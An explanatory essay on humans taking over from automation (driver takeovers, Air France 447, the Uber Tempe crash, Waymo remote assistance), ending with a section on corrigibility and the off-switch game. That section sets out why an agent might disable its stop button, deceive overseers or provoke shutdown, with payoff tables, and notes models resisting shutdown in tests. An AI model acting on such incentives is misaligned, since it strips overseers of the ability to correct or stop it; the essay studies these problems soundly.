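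Drivers generally take over more slowly when they have more time. The mean takeover time was 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds when there was no immediate danger. Drivers use the extra time to check their mirrors and adjust their seats, so a slow takeover can mean that the driver is being careful.

Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same studies:

| Condition | Average change in takeover time |
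|---|---|
| Large time budget instead of a small one | +1.35 seconds |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 seconds |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 seconds |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 seconds |
| Watching or reading something, hands free | +0.29 seconds |
| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 seconds |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 second |
| Sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal | −1.41 seconds |

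The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and the type of signal each rest on five or fewer studies. There is stronger evidence that holding a phone delays the driver. The delay is an extra 1.33 seconds, during which a car at motorway speed travels 48 metres. Drivers in the experiments who watched a fixed screen with their hands empty lost much less time, which suggests that much of the delay comes from freeing the hands.

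These averages probably make takeovers look easier than they are. Nearly all the studies used simulators, where drivers expect something to happen and often practise first. The averages also leave out participants who never reacted. Crashes also depend on the slowest drivers, such as those who have fallen asleep. Zhang and colleagues warn that their results cannot establish what time budget is safe.

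Takeovers can be faster on real roads. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 papers, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) calculated an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four vehicle manufacturers had recorded. The drivers were probably mostly test drivers, whose job is to watch the road, so the average is a poor guide to how quickly a customer using a phone would take over.

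### Quick responses and good ones

A driver who takes over quickly may still drive unsafely, for example by wrenching the wheel half a second after the alarm and swerving in front of a truck in the next lane. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders*, point out that fast responses can come with abrupt braking and small safety margins. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites an experiment in which drivers reacted fastest with 3 seconds' warning but most safely with 7.

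Researchers have recommended fixed time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds for taking over. In eight of the eleven studies that Liang and colleagues list in their review, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested. Finding that 7 seconds works better than 4 doesn't show that 7 is enough.

Liang and colleagues propose that the car should instead predict how long this driver will need in this situation, then add a buffer for the manoeuvre. In the studies they reviewed, the average driver took 2.65 seconds to respond, and the recommended budgets left another 6 seconds. They also expect very early warnings to do some harm, because drivers may mistake them for false alarms.

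In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), the same three researchers tested the buffer in a simulator with 57 people. Drivers performed best and felt most comfortable when they had about 5 to 6 seconds left after responding. But every driver had the same budget of 7 seconds, so those with 5 or 6 seconds left were the ones who had responded within 1 or 2 seconds, and they may have been better drivers. Researchers would have to give slow responders more time to find out whether the buffer itself helps.

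Sleepiness can make takeovers slower and worse. Zhang and colleagues could not include drowsiness in their analysis because most studies had not recorded it. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* (Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 24 people who were short of sleep could nap in a simulator for up to an hour. They were then asked to take over driving within 30 seconds. Those who woke from light sleep took longer than those who were already awake, and those who woke from deeper sleep made more driving errors afterwards. Their hearts beat faster while their brain activity still resembled sleep, so a driver in this state may feel stressed while thinking slowly.

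### The ironies of automation

Engineers often automate a task because people are slow and make mistakes, then rely on a person to take over when the machine fails. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why this goes wrong, using industrial plant operators as the main example.

Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including abnormal conditions, which are the hardest to handle. Handling them takes skill, but people lose skills they don't use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner keeps overshooting the target. After years of watching the automatic controls, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner. When a person has to take over, they need more skill than usual because something has usually gone wrong.

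The operator also needs to know what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the state of the process. Someone who has to take over in a few seconds must act without that knowledge. The automatic controls can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until they no longer can.

Later evidence supports much of this but suggests that some skills last better than others. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation switched off. Their ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand had mostly remained intact. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were without a map display, deciding what to do next, and recognizing failed instruments. If this holds more widely, long use of automation mostly weakens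 people's ability to understand a situation and decide what to do.

Bainbridge argues that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because their operators almost never get to practise on the job. Rare failures therefore give a company a reason to cut training when its operators need it more.

### Watching for something that rarely happens

An operator who has to notice a fault without an alarm must also stay attentive, but Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. The claim goes back to experiments in the 1940s by the psychologist Norman Mackworth, in which people watched a clock hand for occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second, and their performance changed little after that.

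Mackworth's observers got worse but still noticed most of the jumps, so "impossible" is too strong for their task. But the jumps came a dozen times every half-hour, whereas a good automated car may go months without making a dangerous mistake. The baggage-screening experiments showed that people miss far more targets when targets are rare.

Attention alone is not enough, because a person can look at the road without following what is happening. Engineers call such a person "out of the loop". In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had people make route decisions with an automatic adviser, which then failed. Those who had relied on the adviser understood the situation less well than people who had worked without it, and were slower to decide after the failure. Participants who had kept part of the decision for themselves were less affected.

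Companies have tried to keep operators alert by giving them small duties. One old method was to make them write down instrument readings every so often, but Bainbridge observes that people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, recovered the flight recorders two years later and published its final report in 2012. The report allows a close comparison between the accident and the steps of a takeover.

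Ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. When the readings no longer matched, the autopilot disconnected and the co-pilot at the controls announced that he was flying the plane. He had noticed the problem and taken control within seconds. He also began to pull the nose up, and within about ten seconds of another sharp input the plane was pointing 11 degrees above level.

The crew only had to hold a suitable pitch and engine thrust, which requires no airspeed reading, and wait for the probes to clear. After 11 seconds the other co-pilot correctly said that they had lost the speeds, but neither pilot connected the fault with the procedure for it. This co-pilot read out the messages on the warning screen, which did not help, while an altitude alarm sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds. He noticed that they were climbing and told his colleague several times to go down. His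 colleague lowered the nose slightly, but the plane kept climbing.

One airspeed display was working again after about half a minute. At 46 seconds a continuous stall warning began, meaning the wings were about to lose lift. A pilot should respond by lowering the nose, but the co-pilot applied full power and raised it, possibly because he thought the plane was going too fast. The warning continued for 54 seconds, and neither man mentioned it.

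The captain, who had been on his break, came back 97 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. By then the plane was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute with its nose up. Within seconds of his return the stall warning stopped, but only because the measured speed was so low that the computers rejected the data the warning depended on. When the co-pilot later pushed the nose down, which was the right response, the data became valid and the warning started again. The plane hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the pilots took over.

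The crew took over very quickly and had more time to act than any driver gets. But they did not understand the situation, and everything they did afterwards depended on understanding it. BEA found that neither co-pilot had trained in flying by hand or handling unreliable airspeed at high altitude, which closely fits Bainbridge's argument. It also blamed the design of the warnings, and concluded that the industry's safety model wrongly assumed that a surprised crew would first steady the aircraft and then diagnose the fault.

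Pilots can manage this takeover, since other crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise and survived. Many of those crews told investigators that they had also doubted the stall warning.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. According to the NTSB's official accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the operator had been driving for about 19 minutes.

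The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack*. The software tracked her but never identified her as a pedestrian, and it sounded no alarm until a fraction of a second before the collision. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. The operator therefore had to notice the danger unprompted.

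The operator of the Uber self-driving car that killed Herzberg was looking down at her phone. The NTSB found that her eyes returned to the road about one second before the impact, and that she began steering 0.02 seconds before it. She responded in about a second, less than half the average for urgent takeovers in the experiments, but this was too late because the car, travelling at 39 miles an hour, covered 17 metres in that time. An alert operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and avoid her, according to SouthGATV's *Feds blame distracted test driver in Uber self-driving car death*.

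The human takeover failed at a different stage in each accident. The operator in Tempe noticed the danger too late to prevent the accident, while the pilots over the Atlantic noticed at once that something was wrong but never understood what it was.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor oversight of its operators as a contributing factor. Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, disputes that ranking. The car had completed the same route 72 times without trouble, and Green considers the loss of vigilance inevitable. That seems too strong, since the operator was distracted by her phone throughout the trip and other operators might have put theirs away. But Uber chose a safety measure that depended on someone staying alert through dozens of uneventful drives. It had cut the number of operators per car from two to one, and it rarely checked the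 recordings from the camera pointed at the operator. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, and the operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

### When events outrun people

Some failures leave no time for any of the steps. On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital switched on new software for sending orders to the stock market. A technician had failed to install it on one of eight servers, and a setting in the new software activated old code on that server. The old code kept sending orders without registering that they had been filled. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than four million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and lost over $460 million.

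Knight was making about 1,500 trades a second, too many for anyone to judge one at a time. It lost about $170,000 a second on average, so if a trader had taken 2.7 seconds to respond, the firm would have lost almost half a million dollars in that time.

Knight's staff had time to intervene during the 45 minutes, but they misdiagnosed the fault and removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which made those servers run the old code as well. Before the market opened, the system had also sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but nobody acted on them because Knight didn't treat such messages as alarms.

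Knight's staff tried to repair the system while it was running. Stopping it would have required much less understanding, and an automatic loss limit would have required none at the time. At the average rate of loss, a $10 million limit would have halted trading after about a minute. Bainbridge had proposed that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and that nobody should build the system if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

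### Improving the odds

Earlier warnings give people more time to take over, but they help least with the failures that are supposed to make human supervision necessary. At 130 km/h, a 10-second warning requires the car to detect the problem 361 metres ahead. Zhang and colleagues recommend sensors with a longer range, or radio messages between vehicles. A car whose map shows that the motorway is about to end can give a minute's notice. But the designers anticipated these situations. In an unknown situation, the system may detect the problem only when it has almost reached it, or may not detect it at all.

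Current cars can give drivers much less warning than the experiments did. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes road tests of two cars that drifted out of their lanes at the limits of their abilities. The cars requested a takeover only about half a second before leaving the lane, so a driver who waited for the request would have had almost no chance to react in time.

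Cameras can also check whether drivers are paying attention. A system that sounded an alarm whenever the operator looked down for more than a few seconds might well have saved Elaine Herzberg. Cameras are good at detecting whether a person's eyes are open and where they are looking, but much worse at detecting whether the person understands the situation. The Air France pilots, for example, were awake and staring at their instruments but did not understand what was happening to the plane.

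Practice improves operators' understanding more directly. After the crash, BEA recommended regular training in recovering from stalls at high altitude, and regulators have since made such training compulsory for airline pilots. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or having them practise on a simulator instead. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so she wanted training to teach general strategies for solving problems. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) adds that people's tendency to vary what they do is often an asset, because procedures and automation depend on it to work at all. Training that only drills fixed responses could weaken that tendency.

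Carmakers can't require their customers to train in a simulator twice a year, as airlines can with their pilots. Someone whose car drives itself on every commute may have little recent practice when they have to take over on an icy road. Drivers also differ in ability. *Highly automated driving* found that the best predictor of whether a driver took over successfully was working memory, which no driving licence test measures.

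Another solution is to keep the person partly in control the whole time. With shared control, a motor gently turns the steering wheel in the direction the software has calculated, and the driver can feel the push and overpower it. Control shifts gradually, so the driver never has to take over all at once. But this removes the main attraction of an automated car, because the driver must keep both hands on the wheel and can't do other things, such as read messages.

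### Cars that ask for help

Designers can also stop relying on the driver in emergencies. The United Nations regulation for Level 3 cars, which applies in Europe and Japan among other places, requires the car to check that its driver is available and to keep driving after it requests a takeover. If the driver hasn't responded after 10 seconds, the car may begin to stop by itself. It must also brake or swerve if a collision is imminent. In effect, the driver is needed mainly for problems that can wait, because a person cannot rescue the car within two or three seconds.

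Mercedes-Benz gives its drivers 10 seconds to take over, Liang and colleagues report in their simulator study. A driver who responded in 2.7 seconds would have more than 7 left, which compares well with most recommended time budgets. But Tomzig and colleagues gave people woken from naps up to 30 seconds, and those who had slept deeply still drove worse afterwards, which is a good reason to forbid drivers to sleep.

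Cars that let the driver look away but may require them to take over remain rare. From 2025 the Mercedes system could drive at up to 95 km/h on German motorways, but only in good conditions, and in early 2026 the company left it out of its revised S-Class because few customers wanted it. Mercedes put more effort into a system that requires the driver to watch the road throughout. Cars that let the driver look away have struggled to compete with such systems and with robotaxis, which need nobody in the driver's seat. Cost and the narrow conditions of use explain this at least as well as the difficulty of taking over does.

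### Flying with fewer pilots

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise on long flights while the other rests. The resting pilot would return if something went wrong. A research team studied the idea for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which published the results in 2025. The team could not show that such flights would be as safe with current cockpits as flights with two pilots at the controls. It was concerned that a lone pilot might fall ill or fall asleep and would have no colleague to catch mistakes, and that the resting pilot would need time to become fully alert.

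Grogginess after waking is hard to solve with a louder alarm. Tomzig and colleagues report that aviation guidelines advise pilots to wait 15 to 20 minutes after a nap before returning to duty. They cite a 2011 Air Canada flight whose first officer resumed work less than a minute after waking. He put the plane into a dive to avoid another aircraft that was not on a collision course, injuring several passengers.

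Air France 447 is mixed evidence on whether a second pilot helps. Two pilots were awake in the cockpit, and they still lost control. But the one who wasn't flying noticed the climb and asked for a descent, and a pilot flying alone would not have had that help. If the captain had been asleep and had followed the guideline to wait 15 minutes after waking before flying, the plane would have hit the sea more than ten minutes before the wait was over.

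EASA has since turned to "smart" cockpits, which would monitor the pilots and help them with failures. It wants to know whether these cockpits make today's two-pilot flights safer before anyone uses them to justify removing a pilot.

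## Supervising from a distance, and supervising many machines at once

A pilot resting during the cruise is responsible for one aircraft and is a few steps from its controls. The people who help driverless taxis share a fleet of thousands and may be on another continent. How far they can take over depends on what they can do over the radio link and how many cars need them at once.

### Remote driving and remote assistance

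In remote driving, a person steers, accelerates and brakes from a distance. In remote assistance, which Waymo uses, a person only advises and the vehicle's software decides. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes the same arrangement for Aurora's driverless trucks. Staff can advise a truck about an unusual road closure, much as a dispatcher would advise a human driver, but they have no way to steer it.

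Aurora was one of seven companies that answered questions from US Senator Edward Markey in early 2026. Only Tesla told him that its staff may drive a car remotely. According to Tesla's letter, they may do so when everything else has failed. They can take control only if the car is moving at 2 miles an hour or less, and it will not go faster than 10 miles an hour while they drive it.

Those limits make sense because it takes time for the camera picture to reach the remote driver and for the command to travel back. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, an analysis of the seven replies by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car covers almost 9 metres at 65 miles an hour, but only 1.3 metres at 10. Tesla's staff can therefore move a stranded car out of a bad spot but cannot prevent an imminent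 crash.

Waymo says it has no remote drivers, though it has built a tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car stops beside the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move off the road at 2 miles an hour. As of February, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

Remote assistance can also go beyond advice. Staff at May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, can approve manoeuvres outside a vehicle's normal driving behaviour. Motional's letter describes cars that stop at an obstacle and send a proposed plan to an agent, who can approve it or suggest another. If the car waits for that approval, a human is in the loop for that manoeuvre, even though the software can still block it.

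### Seventy agents for 3,000 cars

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. About half its agents work in Arizona and Michigan, and the other half work in the Philippines. A team based entirely in the United States deals with collisions and the police.

Markey's office also asked how long a message takes to travel between a vehicle and its remote staff:

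| Company | Can staff drive remotely? | Delay in one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Gave no figure |
| May Mobility | No | 100 to 140 milliseconds, 500 at worst |
| Motional | No | 300 milliseconds to the agent, 80 back |
| Nuro | No | 200 milliseconds |
| Tesla | Yes, at up to 10 miles an hour | Gave no figure |
| Waymo | No, apart from the 2-mile-an-hour tool | 150 milliseconds in the US, 250 from abroad |
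| Zoox | No | 333 milliseconds at worst |

Markey's office sees these differences as a safety risk, since no federal standard sets a limit and each company has chosen its own. The risk would be serious if staff were driving, but the extra tenth of a second from the Philippines matters much less when they are giving advice, because an agent also needs time to look at the scene and answer. Waymo says the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds", and a car at 25 miles an hour travels 11 metres every second. Advice from any Waymo centre would usually come too late to prevent a collision, and the company does not rely on it for that.

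All seven companies refused to say how often their cars need help, which would be more useful to know. In its letter, Waymo called the number a trade secret and argued that a raw count would mislead, because the software resolves most of its requests before anyone answers. Waymo could avoid that problem by publishing only the number of answers its cars used. Motional did disclose that unusual stationary obstacles caused about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and cause about 6% now. But those are shares of an undisclosed total, so they don't show how much the total has fallen.

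Waymo's other figures do limit how much help its agents could be giving. Its 400,000 trips a week come to about 2,400 an hour, or 34 for each agent on duty. Even if the agents never paused, they could spend only about a minute and three-quarters on each trip, on average. That is far too little time for people to be secretly driving the cars, but enough that most trips could include some help.

The staffing ratio may have changed since February. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that Waymo had 4,000 cars in October and wants 20,000 by the end of 2027. At February's ratio, a fleet that size would need about 470 agents on duty at once. Waymo expects to need fewer, because its cars make fewer requests per mile as the software improves.

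### A wrong answer in Austin

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. Texas law required traffic to wait. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of what followed. The car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. There was no crash. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, three of them before the Waymo sent its question.

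The car had correctly stopped before the human's answer led it to make a mistake. All seven companies had assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but his office argues that this incident casts doubt on that claim.

A car can reject an agent's bad advice much more easily when its sensors can detect the problem, such as a cyclist in the suggested path. But the car in Austin presumably sent its question because its software was uncertain about the bus's signals, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer.

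Markey's office also raises the possibility that the agent had no US driving licence or saw an outdated picture. Neither seems likely, because the agent was in Michigan, not the Philippines, and the stop arms were still out when the car moved off. The NTSB had not determined a cause when it published its account in March.

A more cautious design would take into account that stopping for a school bus usually takes a minute or so, while passing one could kill a child. Waymo could require two agents to agree before a car passes anything that might be a school bus, although both might make the same mistake if they see the same unclear picture.

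Waymo's problems with school buses came from its software as well as from bad advice. The company had already issued a recall in December 2025 because the software could let cars pass a stopped bus after slowing down or stopping. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported in November that federal regulators were examining whether the repair had worked, because most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished updating the cars.

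### How many machines one person can handle

Researchers who study teams of robots call the number of machines one person can handle the fan-out. The computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich described it in 2003 using two quantities. Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to deal with it before it can work alone again:

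fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a robot works alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, one person can handle ten robots. While the person helps one of them, the other nine are working.

This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the robots need attention one at a time and that the person understands each situation immediately. In 2008 the engineers Missy Cummings and Paul Mitchell added to the calculation the time that machines spend waiting for the person to become free and to work out what is going on. If each robot in the example waits a minute on average, adding that minute to the interaction time lowers the fan-out from 10 to 5.5.

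The same reasoning applies to a fleet of taxis. The real rates aren't public, so suppose each of 3,000 cars asks for help once an hour and each request takes an agent one minute. The fan-out is 59 / 1 + 1 = 60, meaning one agent can handle 60 cars. The fleet therefore needs 50 agents at work on average, which leaves 20 free if 70 are on duty.

If the requests arrive independently, 20 spare agents are plenty. A formula that the Danish engineer Agner Erlang developed for telephone exchanges implies that only about one request in 200 would have to wait, and the average wait for those requests would be three seconds.

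Now suppose a power cut triples the requests, from 50 a minute to 150. The fleet needs 150 agents, but the 70 on duty can answer only 70 requests a minute, so the queue grows by 80 cars every minute for as long as requests arrive at that rate. After ten minutes, 800 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait more than 11 minutes for an answer. If requests then returned to 50 a minute, the agents would need another 40 minutes to clear the queue.

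A real queue would eventually level off, because a waiting car doesn't send new requests. At these rates, that would happen once more than half the fleet was standing still.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog.

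In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had no notable trouble with the dark signals for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level, and some cars waited at intersections for an answer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times during those 11 hours, though Waymo points out that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. In over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, put the number of retrievals at 63 or more.

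The city's account describes how the delays affected other people. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The dispatchers had the authority to order the cars out of the way but could not move them, so they had to wait in the hotline's queue. The agency cautions that its records cannot fully separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the power cut.

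Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems mostly right, although the rule that made the cars wait for confirmation was part of their software. Cummings argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the episode showed that remote assistance needs to be regulated.

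Waymo has chosen to prepare for the next power cut by reducing the number of requests rather than hiring more agents. In the example above, 100 of the 150 agents would have nothing to do on a normal day. An alert now warns staff when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase, and staff can mark a whole area as blacked out so that the cars there send fewer requests. Because all the requests have the same cause, one person can deal with hundreds of them in a single decision. But that person has to recognize the cause quickly, and a mistake would affect every car in the area.

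### Failures that happen together

A small team can supervise a large fleet only if the cars get into trouble at different times. Assuming that failures are independent also makes three backup computers look safer than they are. But cars in the same city share streets, weather, mobile networks and software, so a single event can affect hundreds of them.

The cause can also be inside the system. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped at once in Wuhan. Police blamed a "system malfunction", according to AP. A screen in one car displayed a message that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came, and the passenger got out alone. Gioino (2026) reports that some passengers were stuck for up to two hours.

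Stalled cars can also block one another. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, this happened to some robotaxis in San Francisco, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. An agent who answers one car's request and then moves on to a car elsewhere cannot see such a jam, so someone has to supervise the whole fleet, with the power to suspend service or clear a street.

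### When the link fails

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut in San Francisco also knocked out mobile networks. An emergency can therefore increase the need for remote help while cutting the connection to the people who provide it.

Most of the seven companies told Markey that their vehicles can reach a minimal risk condition without a connection, usually by pulling over. His office objects that this assumes the car can always do so without advice. The objection is fair when a car faces an obstacle it can't interpret, but a design that stops safely when the link fails is still much better than one that needs the link to stop. The greater danger is to other people, because several hundred stopped cars could block the roads that fire engines need after an earthquake, even if each car is safe where it parked.

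A slow link is normal for distant spacecraft. A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars. When NASA's Perseverance rover landed there in February 2021, the signal took more than 11 minutes and the descent took about seven, so the rover was already on the ground when its controllers learned that it had entered the atmosphere. They had made their decisions beforehand, by choosing the landing area, testing the software and loading a map of the hazards the rover should avoid.

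Decisions made in advance can also protect a machine from its controllers' mistakes. In July 2023 NASA accidentally sent the Voyager 2 probe a command that pointed its antenna two degrees away from Earth, which cut off contact. Engineers had programmed the probe to reset its orientation several times a year. The next reset was due in October, but NASA restored contact in August by sending a very powerful signal.

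On a battlefield, an enemy may jam the link to a drone at any moment, so its commander has to decide beforehand what it should do if it loses contact. Limiting the area where it can operate works only while the drone can determine its position, and the enemy may be jamming satellite navigation too. A time limit needs only a clock, and it also limits how far the drone can go. A drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour and must end its mission within six minutes of losing contact cannot get more than 10 kilometres from where it lost contact. Limiting the task, for example to attacking radars, is less dependable because the drone has to identify its targets correctly.

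Limits on where and how long a machine can operate reduce the harm it can do, even in situations nobody foresaw. But limits set before launch cannot reflect news that arrives later, such as a ceasefire or a column of refugees entering the area.

Whether such limits count as supervision depends on when the next message can get through. A supervisor must be able to correct or stop a machine, and nobody can do that while it is out of reach. The controllers of a Mars rover still supervise its mission because they examine what it has done, usually once a day, and approve the next plan before it continues. A rover that stops and waits for instructions rarely comes to harm. The controllers could not supervise its landing, which was over before they could react. A commander who sends out a drone that will attack even if jamming cuts the link has authorized the attack and can be responsible for the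 limits on it, but is not supervising it, because any correction would arrive after people had been killed.

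## Stopping an AI agent that pursues its own task

When a drone loses its radio link, its commander can no longer control it, but the drone did not cause the loss. An AI agent on a computer might cause a loss of control itself, because it can write programs, copy files, change settings and send messages. The last premise of the argument from takeover, that the system lets control pass, therefore depends on the agent's behaviour as well as on a working stop button.

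### Why an agent might avoid shutdown

Suppose a company tells an agent to fix as many software bugs as it can by Friday, and a manager wants to shut it down on Wednesday. If the agent ranks its options only by the number of bugs fixed, it will rank a plan that keeps it running until Friday above one that ends on Wednesday, even if it has no survival instinct. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes this point by repeating co-author Stuart Russell's remark that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead.

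Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, asked how to build an agent without this incentive. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction, and they require at least that it:

- tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off;
- does not manipulate or deceive them;
- repairs safety measures such as a stop button if they break, or at least reports the fault;
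- preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, including in any new agents it creates.

A corrigible agent need not obey everyone. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes it from a submissive agent, which follows any instruction, even a malicious one. According to the paper, no one has yet solved the problem of building an agent that accepts legitimate correction but refuses misuse.

Programmers can easily make a simple program stop when someone presses a button. The difficulty begins with an agent capable enough to consider disabling the button or talking people out of pressing it. One obvious remedy is to reward the agent for shutting down. Suppose it expects 10 points for finishing its task, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button first. For a cost of 1 point, it can either disable the button or trick someone into pressing it. Its average score then depends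 on the reward for shutting down:

| Reward for shutting down | Leaves the button alone | Disables it | Gets someone to press it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 9 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 16 | 13 | 9 | 15 |

Soares and colleagues prove more generally that an agent is indifferent to being shut down only if its reward for shutdown exactly matches the value of carrying on. If the reward is too low, the agent has an incentive to prevent the shutdown. If it is too high, the agent has an incentive to cause it, perhaps by deliberately doing harm so that its alarmed programmers press the button.

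*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that indifference is fragile. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an approach in which a machine learns what a person wants by interacting with them.) If disabling the button added 1 point to the agent's score instead of lowering it, for instance by freeing some memory, disabling it would score 11 in the middle row and the agent would do it.

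In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that agents that meet a few seemingly harmless conditions will often try to stop people from pressing their shutdown button, or to get people to press it, even when they must give something up to do so. One condition is that the agent cares only about what happens after it tampers with the button, not about the tampering itself. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Thorstad replies that an agent with any respect for human wishes would care about defying a request to stop, much as a dog that wants to eat something disgusting on a walk drops it when told to. An urgent request to stop is also evidence, because the people making it have probably seen something wrong.

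This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that any agent with goals will resist being stopped. It is less reassuring about a particular agent, because its developers still have to give it that respect and check that they succeeded. Some models have resisted shutdown in tests, but Thorstad considers the evidence far too limited to show that they would resist when the result would be a catastrophe.

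Another approach is to train the agent not to prefer running for longer. Carissa Cullen and colleagues, whose experiments Thorstad describes, trained agents to collect coins on a grid where stepping on a button made the game last longer. Ordinary agents often learned to press the button to collect more coins. The specially trained agents were about as likely to choose the short game as the long one, and collected nearly as many coins as possible in whichever they chose. Thorstad objects that this imposes a "safety tax". If the short game offers 1 coin and the long one 100, an agent that chooses at random averages 50.5 coins, about half of what it could get by always choosing the long game.

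### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed making the agent unsure what people want, so that it has a reason to let them decide. In their game, a robot considers an action worth U to a person. The person knows U but the robot does not. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

Acting is worth E[U], the average of U over everything the robot thinks possible, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers to a rational person, that person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. The result is whichever is larger, U or 0, so deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)]. In each possible case, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0, so the same must be true of its average:

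E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Deferring is therefore never worse than the robot's best alternative. It is better if the action could either help or do harm and the robot's estimates allow for both.

An agent is about to delete some files that it believes are duplicates. It estimates that deleting them is worth +10 with probability 0.6, and −10 with probability 0.4 because they may be the only copies. Deleting them immediately therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, while switching off is worth 0. If the agent first asks a person who knows the files, that person will allow the deletion only if the files are duplicates, so asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

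People make mistakes, however. If the person gives the wrong answer with probability e, the value of deferring falls to:

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

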